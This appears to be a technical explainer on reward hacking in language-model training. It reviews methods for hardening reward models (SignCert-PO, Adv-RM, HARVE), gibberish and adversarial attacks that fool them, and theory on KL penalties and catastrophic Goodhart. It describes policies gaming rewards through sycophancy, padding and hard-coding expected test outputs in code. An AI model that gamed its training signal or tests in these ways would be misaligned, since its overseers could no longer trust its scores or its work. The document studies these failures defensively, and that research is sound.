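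Such reversals are common because the method sets $\epsilon$ in each batch so that a chosen share of answers, 40% in some experiments, gets the opposite sign.

The adversary may choose different weights for each answer, which makes the scores more pessimistic than any single reward model could produce. But Ono and colleagues show that using one set of worst-case weights for all answers would apply the same penalty to reliable and unreliable scores.

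The experiments trained language models to summarise posts (TL;DR) and to follow instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table shows how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to human-written reference answers. UWO is the variance-penalised ensemble, BSPO changes how the reward model learns, and AdvPO trains against the worst reward in a region estimated from the reward model's training data.

| Task and model | Before training | Dr.GRPO | UWO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
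|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

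SignCert-PO came first in five of six settings. The gains were large for the smallest model and small for the two 3-billion-parameter models. On AlpacaFarm, plain Dr.GRPO made both of these models worse than before training, and SignCert-PO avoided this. However, several of the competing results come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the judge's win rate, much as the regret experiments relied on a stronger reward model.

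Other measurements support their explanation. On TL;DR, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50% under Dr.GRPO but stayed near 60% under SignCert-PO. The method gave its largest gains when the reward model had learned from only 116,000 comparisons, and it added almost no training time. It did not replace the KL penalty, since with a KL coefficient of 0.001 the true reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

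The radius measures how sensitive a score is, not whether it is right. If annotators consistently favoured padding, the reward model may give padded answers a large advantage that no small change in its weights would reverse. The certificate also covers only the last layer. A smaller change spread over the whole network can flip a sign, though in tests, answers with a large radius also tended to withstand such changes.

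### Who has to run the training

All these penalties depend on the policy as well as on the answer. In the closed form, the worst reward for a policy is

$$R^*=r\,P-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-gP}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}},$$

where $L$, $g$ and the divergence all come from that policy's occupancy measure. A developer who publishes a fixed reward model has no such policy to insert.

Publishing the worst reward for one particular policy as a fixed score would replace one kind of gaming with another. For the policy that always pads, $R^*$ gives the curt answer −0.6, the padded one −0.53 and the flattering one 1.73. The next policy, trained on these numbers, would learn to flatter every time. But the set also contains a reward with the padding and flattery values swapped, under which flattery is worth −0.53.

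Max-min training therefore protects only a developer who controls the policy's training. Anyone else who trains on the same reward model can leave out the penalty or use a different reference policy, for which the correlation may be lower. SignCert-PO is easier to pass on because it needs no training data from the reward model's developer, but whoever trains the policy must still choose to use it and have access to the reward model's internal features. The bank has even less control, because its applicants decide for themselves how to respond.

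A publisher could lower the scores of answers that are rare under its own reference policy. But the reduction would have to be the same whether a policy gives such an answer once in a million prompts or every time.

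## Can gaming be found and trained away before deployment?

A developer who publishes a reward model cannot control how others train on it, but can look for its mistakes before releasing it. In adversarial training, the developer searches for bad answers that score highly, adds them to the training data as examples of bad answers, and trains the reward model again. This is a form of DRO in which nobody writes down the uncertainty set. The set $S(r)$ contains whatever bad answers the search can find against the reward model $r$, and the ideal objective is

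$$\min_r\;\Big\{L(r)+\max_{(x,y)\in S(r)}\log\big(1+\exp[\,r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\,]\big)\Big\},$$

where $L(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the original comparisons and $y_0$ is an ordinary answer to the same prompt. In practice, developers mix the answers they find into the training data, so they reduce an average loss over the set instead of the maximum.

The bank could compute the worst reach exactly. A search over texts gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, because it may miss worse answers. If a search finds nothing, either the reward model is sound or the search is weak.

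### A policy that looks for mistakes

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning as the search. Their method, Adv-RM, needs two reward models with scores scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first, $R_1$, is the target, and the second, $R_2$, helps to identify its mistakes. An attacking policy starts as an ordinary language model and learns to maximise

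$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives the reference policy's answers to the prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

The weight $\lambda$, which Bukharin and colleagues set between 8 and 12, directs the search towards bad answers. Suppose the threshold is 0, the first answer scores 1 and −1 on the two models, and the second scores 6 and 2. The models disagree more about the second answer, but both score it above average. With $\lambda=10$, the first answer gets a reward of 11 and the second gets −14, so the policy learns to produce answers like the first.

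Bukharin and colleagues counted the attack as a success when the target rated an answer above average and a gold model rated it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On 128 test prompts, the best of four attempts succeeded on every prompt. A policy trained on the target for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 1.3% of prompts. On the training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 92.9% of the time. Its success rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights on the two models and to zero without the threshold.

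They then attacked three large public reward models. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the target preferred the worse answer.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Nonsense inside a long answer |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Missing punctuation |

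The human figures come from about 50 pairs per target. Attacks on one reward model worked weakly or not at all on the others, so a developer has to search for attacks on the model it will publish.

### Two rounds of retraining

To turn attacks into training data, Adv-RM keeps only answers that score above the threshold and on which the two models disagree by more than 1.96 standard deviations relative to the reference policy's answers. It pairs each attack with an answer from the reference policy that $R_1$ scores above average, and labels the attack as the worse of the two without anyone checking the label.

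Disagreement becomes informative when it is large, which supports the labels. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was only −0.05 among the reference policy's own answers, but −0.70 among the attacks. Bukharin and colleagues therefore use disagreement to find bad answers and doubt that it works well as a score penalty during policy training.

They added about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, so they stopped. Adding many more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble each other and the reward model overfits to them. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

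Policies trained on the hardened reward model improved on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. The best gold reward in the simulated setting rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that training for too long did less harm. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary model.

The failed attacks after round two show that the reward model withstands Adv-RM's own search. The policy results are better evidence that it withstands other attacks, because ordinary policy training wasn't used to find the examples. But ordinary training was also a much weaker attack, with a success rate of 1.3%.

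### Mistakes that both models share

Adv-RM relies on disagreement between reward models, so, like an ensemble, it can miss errors the models share. Its objective even steers the search away from those errors. If both models give a padded answer 3 points, the attacking policy receives a reward of $3-10\times3=-27$ at $\lambda=10$ and learns to avoid padding. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that every reward model overrates.

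*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested Adv-RM on three familiar kinds of gaming. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length is the average number of tokens in a response. Code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table gives the paper's results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

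| Training | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO, mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO, Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| PPO, retrained on an attacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO, with auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM prevented about 72% of the increase in length that PPO caused, 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in code gaming. It did only a little better than averaging an ensemble. Retraining on the outputs of a different attacker, built to score high while evading a detector, helped somewhat more. That detector, the auditor in the last row, reads the reward model's internal representation of an answer and lowers the reward if the answer looks like gaming.

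Beigi and colleagues developed the auditor and ran the competing methods themselves, so the size of its lead is uncertain. But the gaming that remained under Adv-RM is what the algebra predicts, and they explain it the same way. They also found that an attacker trained only on code gaming became 22.5% more sycophantic, so a search on one task may miss effects on another.

### Several kinds of attack at once

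A developer can widen the set by training against several searches. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this for reward models and for two kinds of model that rank search results. During training they make a small change to an answer $y$, which gives $\tilde y$, and add a penalty proportional to

$$\max\{0,\;r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\}^2,$$

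so a random edit or an irrelevant sentence should not raise the score. Their combined method does this with three kinds of change and also trains against small shifts in the numbers that represent each token.

The test attacks are much stronger than the changes used in training. Each one edits a rejected answer for up to 512 steps, scoring up to 256 versions per step, until the answer outscores the preferred one. The exception is sentence insertion, which succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to the preferred answer raises its score at all. The table shows the results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Failed attacks count as 512 steps in the average.

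| Attack | Used in training? | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and word edits | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Inserted sentences | Yes | 2.3% | 0.03% | – | – |
| Swaps proposed by a language model | No | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The reward model made attackers take nearly three times as many steps when they used the two editing attacks it had trained on, and about a third of those attacks failed. When they used the attack it had not trained on, they needed 70% more steps and still nearly always succeeded.

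Training against one attack gave some protection against others. When Tamber and colleagues trained only against gradient-guided swaps, at high strength, the success rate fell to 42.0% for those swaps and to 30.3% for character and word edits, which the training had not included. Swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 89.7% of the time. This may be because the first two attacks leave garbled text, while a language model suggests replacements that fit the context. Training against one attack can also make another more successful. Training only against shifts in the token representations raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.3% to about 4% at both the lowest and the highest strength.

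Any of these defences looks better than it is when tested against an attack with a small search budget. On one of the search models, Tamber and colleagues compared the full attack, which could score up to 131,072 edited texts, with a version limited to 8,192. The hardened model's advantage looked much larger under the smaller budget.

### Policies trained on the hardened model

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies on their reward models, with KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained on the hardened models stayed closer to the reference policy, and stronger hardening led to lower KL divergence per token. This is consistent with less gaming, but it could also mean that the hardened models give less reward for any change, good or bad.

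The judged preferences help to separate these explanations. Gemini 3 Flash, another language model, compared the answers of 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts.

| Hardening | KL coefficient | Hardened model's policy preferred | Tie | Ordinary model's policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
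| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences in the judge's average scores are statistically significant but small. Medium and high strength did not differ significantly at either coefficient. The high-strength reward model was slightly less accurate on ordinary comparisons than the unhardened one but trained a better policy. A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy on ordinary comparisons could therefore pick the wrong one.

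### High scores for gibberish

Adv-RM's attacking policy starts as a language model, so the text it writes is more or less readable. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, did not require readable text and ran two versions of a search that uses only the target reward model's scores. The texts it found mix fragments of several languages, code and repeated strings, and no reader would take them for answers.

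| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Beats GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: mean score | Beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Search, version 1 | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Search, version 2 | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave random tokens low scores, so a developer who tested it on random nonsense would have concluded that it handles nonsense well. A check on shorter texts could have been just as misleading. In one version of the search, the gibberish scored about 7 on average when Zhang and colleagues cut it to 1,792 tokens, and above 30 at its full length of 2,048.

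The result shows that some texts with very high scores are ones that a search for readable mistakes would rarely find. Zhang and colleagues leave training on such texts to future work, and as far as the paper reports, neither model had gone through adversarial training. The result therefore doesn't show that Adv-RM or combined training would fail against their search.

Ordinary policy training may never reach this gibberish either, since the search that found it used no KL penalty. Suppose a reference policy gives each of the gibberish's 2,048 tokens a probability of one in a thousand. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the penalty for always producing that text would be about 141 points, far more than the 26 points by which the best gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would be only about 14 points, and the gibberish would still score higher.

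### Thirteen patterns of gaming

Plausible answers with a hidden flaw are a more likely problem for someone who relies on an assistant's advice. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026; not the Liu and colleagues of earlier sections) introduces a test for these called RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, covering 13 patterns. For the eight patterns from law, policy and compliance, lawyers prepared good answers and a language model rewrote each to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The other five patterns come from an existing public test.

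Eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the 967 test pairs. The table shows how often they gave the good answer the higher score, as an average over the models and for the worst model on each pattern.

| Flaw in the worse answer | Average | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | 77% | 34% |
| Legal jargon as padding | 78% | 61% |
| Irrelevant citations | 71% | 46% |
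| Missing part of a legal test | 62% | 46% |
| Burden of proof reversed | 97% | 87% |
| Reasoning bent towards the user's wishes | 84% | 51% |
| Disclaimers in place of an answer | 87% | 64% |
| Necessary caveats removed | 60% | 21% |
| Answer to a similar question | 67% | 45% |
| Answer to an altered instruction | 68% | 43% |
| Confident factual errors | 72% | 62% |
| Subtle natural errors | 90% | 88% |
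| Hand-made distractors | 66% | 43% |

Liu and colleagues report severe failures, which they define as scoring the good answer higher in 30% of pairs or fewer, but only one of the 104 combinations of model and pattern meets that definition. In that case, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher in 21% of pairs when the other answer left out necessary caveats. Nine more combinations fall below 50%, and three of the eight models have no result below 50%. The weaknesses differ so much between models that an average over patterns hides them. For example, the model with the 21% result was right in all the pairs about the burden of proof.

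### Editing the reward head

HARVE, the remedy in the same paper, changes only the weights $w$ of the reward head, which gives a representation $h$ the score $w^\top h$. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues pick the three or four professional patterns on which it does worst in the training pairs. For each pattern they take the pairs that fool the model and average the difference in $h$ between the flawed and the good answer. This gives one direction per pattern. With $P$ for the projection onto the space that these directions span, the new weights are

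$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw.$$

A step along one of the directions now changes the score by $(1-\alpha)\,w^\top v$ instead of $w^\top v$, so it has no effect at $\alpha=1$. Dual norm regularisation similarly reduces the weight on directions that are easy to game, but HARVE finds the directions from examples rather than from a measure of how hard each change is to make.

Liu and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ between 1.10 and 2.50, all above 1, so the edited models reverse the old preference rather than just removing it. At 1.25, a step that used to add 0.4 points now subtracts 0.1. The reversal may be useful on a fixed set of pairs, but a policy could exploit it by moving the other way, for example by adding needless caveats. Nobody has checked this, because the paper does not train any policies on the edited models.

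The average results over the eight models depend heavily on which patterns were used to find the directions for the edit. The last two rows show results for the patterns from the public test, which were not used.

| Test pairs | Before | After HARVE |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns chosen for editing | 62.3% | 86.2% |
| All other patterns | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Off-topic answers (two patterns) | 66.8% | 72.5% |
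| Style over substance (three patterns) | 79.8% | 78.7% |

The gain on the chosen patterns is large for a method that uses at most 80 training pairs per model and no further training. On the other patterns, the gain is about one point, and most of it comes from three of the eight models. Three others got worse, although the paper's text says all eight improved. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of general comparisons and 157 benchmark pairs raised the score on the chosen patterns to only 69.6%, but on the others to 82.1%. This comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, because its training pairs covered all eight professional patterns.

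### When a search finds nothing

In these experiments, training removed much of the weakness that its own search had exposed, but far less of what other attacks or patterns exposed. The improvements in policy training show that some protection carries over to a different optimiser, at least one constrained by a KL penalty. They give little reason to expect similar protection against a stronger optimiser.

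Suppose a developer draws 1,000 answers from the reference policy, checks them all and finds no gaming. The developer can then be 95% confident that gaming makes up less than about 0.3% of the policy's answers. If the true rate is 0.3% and the reward model overrates those answers by one point, training with a KL coefficient of 0.1 multiplies their odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The trained policy would then game the score in about 98% of its answers. An attacking policy searches much harder than random sampling does, but there is no comparable formula for how common the mistakes it misses could be.

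*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes another method that generates failures and retrains on them, using about 5% of the examples. It reports better resistance to unfamiliar changes in the text but does not claim universal robustness, because generating every possible failure may be intractable.

A developer can at least measure how well protection carries over to new attacks by keeping one kind of attack out of training and running it at the end, with a budget as large as a determined user might have. Each attack can serve as this test only once. If the result is disappointing and the developer trains against that attack too, its success rate will fall, but the developer will need another unused attack to find out whether protection against other attacks has improved.

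## Why do uncertainty sets fail for learned policies?

The bank can make its set of prices large enough to be fairly confident that it contains the true reach. A developer who tries the same with a policy runs into several problems, and solving one usually doesn't solve the others.

### How wide a KL ball has to be

Suppose a trained policy always gives a kind of answer that the reference policy gives with probability $p$. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at least $\log(1/p)$, so a KL ball around the reference policy needs at least that radius to contain the trained policy. If the reference policy gives that kind of answer once in a billion times, the radius must be at least 20.7 nats.

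But for every other event with a probability of at least $p$, a ball that wide also contains a distribution that makes the event certain. If a reward model misjudges one in a billion of the reference policy's answers, its worst-case error over the ball is 100%. The table shows how rare such errors must be to keep the worst-case error below 50% or 100%.

| Response that the ball should contain | Radius in nats | Errors rarer than this keep the worst case below 50% | Errors rarer than this keep it below 100% |
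|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 samples | 1.8 | 1 in 156 | 1 in 6 |
| Best of 1,000 samples | 5.9 | 1 in 540,000 | 1 in 370 |
| Always a one-in-a-million answer | 13.8 | 1 in 4 trillion | 1 in a million |
| Always a one-in-a-billion answer | 20.7 | 1 in 4 quintillion | 1 in a billion |

The developer must choose between a small ball that may leave out the trained policy and a large one in which nearly every reward model looks equally bad. No radius avoids this choice, because including a policy that always gives a response of probability $p$ requires the same minimum radius as letting an error of probability $p$ become certain.

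If the ball is centred on a collection of recorded answers, it contains only reweighted versions of that collection, even if its radius is infinite. A policy that writes a single new text therefore lies outside it. A Wasserstein ball can include new texts, but we must first define a distance between texts.

A developer who controls the optimisation can reply that such a large ball is unnecessary. Best-of-1,000 sampling moves at most 5.9 nats from the reference policy, and even this figure overstates the danger. The method can return a misjudged answer only if at least one of the 1,000 samples is misjudged. If the reward model misjudges one answer in 100,000, best-of-1,000 returns a misjudged answer at most 1% of the time, whereas the worst case in a KL ball with a radius of 5.9 is 57%. Limiting how much more common any answer can become is therefore much more useful here than limiting divergence.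 *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adds a penalty to best-of-$n$ so that its performance does not decline as $n$ grows, on the reasoning that answers unlikely under the reference policy are more open to reward hacking. Its guarantee compares the result only with policies that stay within the reference policy's support.

Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. In the experiments of Wang, Liu and Blanchet, which used no KL penalty, plain PPO had moved 27 nats by the time its gold reward peaked. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy gives any answer at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy does, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. If scores span 3 points and $\beta=0.2$, the factor is about 3.3 million, so errors that the reference policy makes once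 in a billion answers would stay below 0.4% of answers. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about ten trillion, which is too large to limit how often those errors occur.

### Texts do not lie at a price from each other

The costs in Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's method depend only on the norm of $x'-x$, so a change costs the same wherever it starts, undoing it costs as much as making it, and going further in the same direction never costs less. These are reasonable assumptions about opening credit lines. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld write that it is unclear whether their analysis applies to any other kind of cost.

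The KL penalty depends on how common an answer is under the reference policy, not on what the answer resembles. A policy that always gives answer $y$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Suppose a customer asks whether a ticket is refundable. The reference policy answers yes 40% of the time and no 40% of the time, and one time in 10,000 it gives the yes answer with a misspelt word. The penalty for always giving either of the common answers is $0.92\beta$. The penalty for always giving the misspelt one is $9.2\beta$, although it differs from the yes answer by a single letter and means the same.

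A policy could switch from always saying yes to always saying no without changing its penalty, no matter how much the two scores differ. The dual norm, which measures how much score can be gained per unit of penalty, has no finite value for such a switch.

The developer could instead define reach in terms of divergence, as the largest rise in average score that a policy can achieve with a KL budget of $d$. If the scores of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, multiplying each answer's probability by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescaling raises the average score by $\lambda s^2$ and uses up $\lambda^2s^2/2$ of the budget. The reach is therefore

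$$s\sqrt{2d}.$$

With a budget of 8 nats, a policy can raise its average score by four standard deviations. Measuring the budget in nats avoids having to define a distance between texts, and the developer can estimate the standard deviation $s$ from a sample of scores. But the formula depends on the scores being normally distributed far into the upper tail, where an ordinary sample contains almost no answers.

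### A small divergence can buy an unlimited score

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers thicker tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every positive $a$. The paper shows that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any target score and any positive KL divergence, however small, some policy within that divergence of the reference exceeds the target.

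To prove this, they choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the share of answers that score above it to $c/t$. Those answers score at least $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the average. For large $t$, the divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score}>t)}.$$

If the tail probability is $e^{-t}$, the logarithm is $t$ and the divergence stays near $c$. If the tail probability is $t^{-3}$, the logarithm is $3\log t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. The table uses $c=10$. The average score rises by about 15 points in every row with the heavy tail and by about 10 with the light tail.

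| Threshold | Share of answers above it after training | KL, heavy tail ($t^{-3}$) | KL, light tail ($e^{-t}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy differs from the reference policy in only one of every 100,000 answers. Its true reward is almost unchanged unless that reward is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also show that such a policy exists for a language model, because each new token extends the text and the score depends only on the finished text.

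Two of the earlier guarantees also fail under heavy tails. The worst-case loss over a KL ball depends on the average of $e^{\ell/\mu}$. When the loss $\ell$ has a heavy tail, this average is infinite for every $\mu$, so the worst-case loss is infinite however small the ball is. Brekelmans and colleagues showed that a KL penalty protects against overrating by an amount $d$ as long as $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{d/\beta}]\le1$. This condition fails for every $\beta$ when $d$ has a heavy tail.

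The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty will more likely raise both the score and the divergence. They worry more about developers who fix the divergence in advance. Once the average score is high, a policy can raise it further without increasing the divergence by making its rare hacks more extreme and its ordinary answers slightly worse.

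Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found a sequence that the larger model scored at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the language model's log-probability of writing that sequence is about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the language model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. If scores were normal, the same divergence could raise the average by more than five standard deviations.

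Zhang and colleagues later found gibberish with far higher scores. With the token probabilities assumed in the previous section, answering with it 1% of the time would still take about 141 nats and add only about a quarter of a point compared with GPT-5's answers. Both searches covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so neither rules out extremes that take fewer nats.

A developer can also remove the heavy tail by capping the score. If scores lie within a range of width $B$, a divergence of $d$ can raise the average by at most $B\sqrt{d/2}$, so with a range of 10 points and a divergence of 0.02, the limit is 1 point. Capping does harm when the true reward itself has extreme values, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading system, which would then have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

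### Why light tails are not enough

When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the KL penalty works surprisingly well. Write the score as $r=r^*+e$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $e$ the error. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by

$$e^{r/\beta}=e^{r^*/\beta}\,e^{e/\beta},$$

where the $e$ in the exponent is the error. If the two parts are independent under the reference policy, and the averages are finite, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $r^*$. The policy earns exactly as much true reward as one that the developer trained on $r^*$ with the same $\beta$. If the true reward has no upper limit, it therefore grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, which is the positive theorem of Kwa and colleagues.

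Suppose the true reward and the error are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. With $\beta=½$, training raises the score by 10 points and the true reward by 2. Training on the true reward would have raised the true reward by the same amount, with a divergence of 2 nats instead of 10. The errors make the score a poor predictor of the true reward and waste most of the divergence, but they do not lower the true reward.

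A reward model's errors usually depend on the answer's quality. Padding, for example, makes an answer worse and also leads the reward model to overrate it. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall during training, which could not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains the fall.

It isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers worth between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. Nearly all answers with very high scores are then mediocre ones with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, their average true reward approaches 1, whereas it would keep rising if the errors were independent of the true reward. A footnote in the paper puts this limit at 0, but it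 is 1 because answers near the top of the range are more likely to pass a high threshold.

### Low average error and high regret

Developers cannot observe whether errors are independent of quality in answers that nobody has judged, but they can measure the average error on data like the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a low enough average error guarantees low regret for the trained policy. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret, and similar problems remain when the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy.

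A reward model can have a small average error and still be very wrong about a rare answer. If answer $y$ makes up a share $\mu(y)$ of the data and the average absolute error is $\varepsilon$, the error on $y$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\mu(y)$. With an average error of 0.001 points, the model could be off by 1,000 points on an answer that makes up one millionth of the data. To guarantee an error below 1 point on that answer, the developer would need an average error below one millionth of a point, and rarer answers would require an even smaller average.

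The chi-squared divergence can turn an average error into a useful limit. Let $\varepsilon_2$ be the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers. The change of measure and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality from the max-min derivation then give

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-r^*]\big|\;\le\;\varepsilon_2\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

With a root-mean-square error of 0.1 points and a chi-squared divergence of 99, the reward model's average error on the policy's answers is at most 1 point. This bound holds for any relation between error and quality, even with a heavy tail, as long as $\varepsilon_2$ is finite. In the second row of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence is only 0.02, but the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

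*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) builds this kind of caution into the choice of answers. Its method samples $n$ answers and gives each a weight of

$$\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the weights average one. Weights therefore grow linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty they grow exponentially. Suppose nearly all answers score 0, and a worthless one with a probability of one in a billion mistakenly scores 10. With $\beta=0.5$, a policy at the optimum of the KL objective gives the worthless answer about a third of the time. With linear weights over the whole distribution, its weight is 21, so its probability rises only to 21 in a billion.

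*Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the linear rule as the more pessimistic of the two and notes an argument that KL penalties can be too weak to prevent reward hacking reliably. But the rule treats a rare excellent answer the same as the worthless one, because both have the same score and reference probability. *Best-of-Tails* also points out that selecting among samples works only if the reference policy produces high-reward answers often enough for some to appear. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that the chi-squared version can be suboptimal when the aim is to win comparisons.

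Ranking accuracy, which most reward model tests report, gives even less protection. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared accuracy with the degree of overoptimisation under best-of-$n$ sampling, found that some reward models did not fit the general trend, and concluded that accuracy alone may not be enough to predict overoptimisation.

### The response depends on the reward model's own errors

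An applicant's reach depends on the bank's weights and the prices of the features. It doesn't depend on which applicants the score misjudges. With a policy, the errors themselves help to determine the response. When optimisation is weak, meaning that $\beta$ is large, training changes the policy's average overrating by approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,r)}{\beta}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)+\mathrm{Cov}(e,r^*)}{\beta},$$

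where the variance and covariances are over the reference policy's answers. The variance is never negative. Training therefore selects for overrated answers unless the reward model tends to underrate good answers and overrate bad ones strongly enough to cancel the variance. A developer who corrects one error also changes which answers the policy moves to, so a set of responses drawn up for the old reward model may not suit the new one.

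The formula for the optimal policy at least makes this dependence explicit, but real training may stop well short of the optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that two reward models with almost any pair of accuracies can differ greatly in how fast they raise the true reward. The slower one gives similar scores to the initial policy's answers. For example, suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 1.01 and 1.00, and another scores them 2 and 0. Both rank the pair correctly, but the first update of ordinary policy-gradient training is 200 times as large with the second. After the same number of steps, the two policies could be very different even though the reward models are equally accurate.

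This can work in the developer's favour. Suppose the reward model's only serious error is on a single answer that the initial policy gives with a probability of one in a billion. If that probability doesn't change, a training run that samples a million answers has about a 0.1% chance of ever generating it. The policy will probably never find the error, although the optimal policy given by the formula would exploit it.

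But many rare answers are combinations of common habits. Suppose there are ten habits, such as opening with praise or repeating the question, and the reference policy shows each independently in one answer out of eight. All ten appear together about once in a billion answers. If each habit adds half a point to the score, training can learn them one at a time, with plenty of examples of each. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy shows each habit 95% of the time and all ten together in 63% of its answers, at a divergence of about 18 nats. A search that tested the habits separately would find errors of only half a point.

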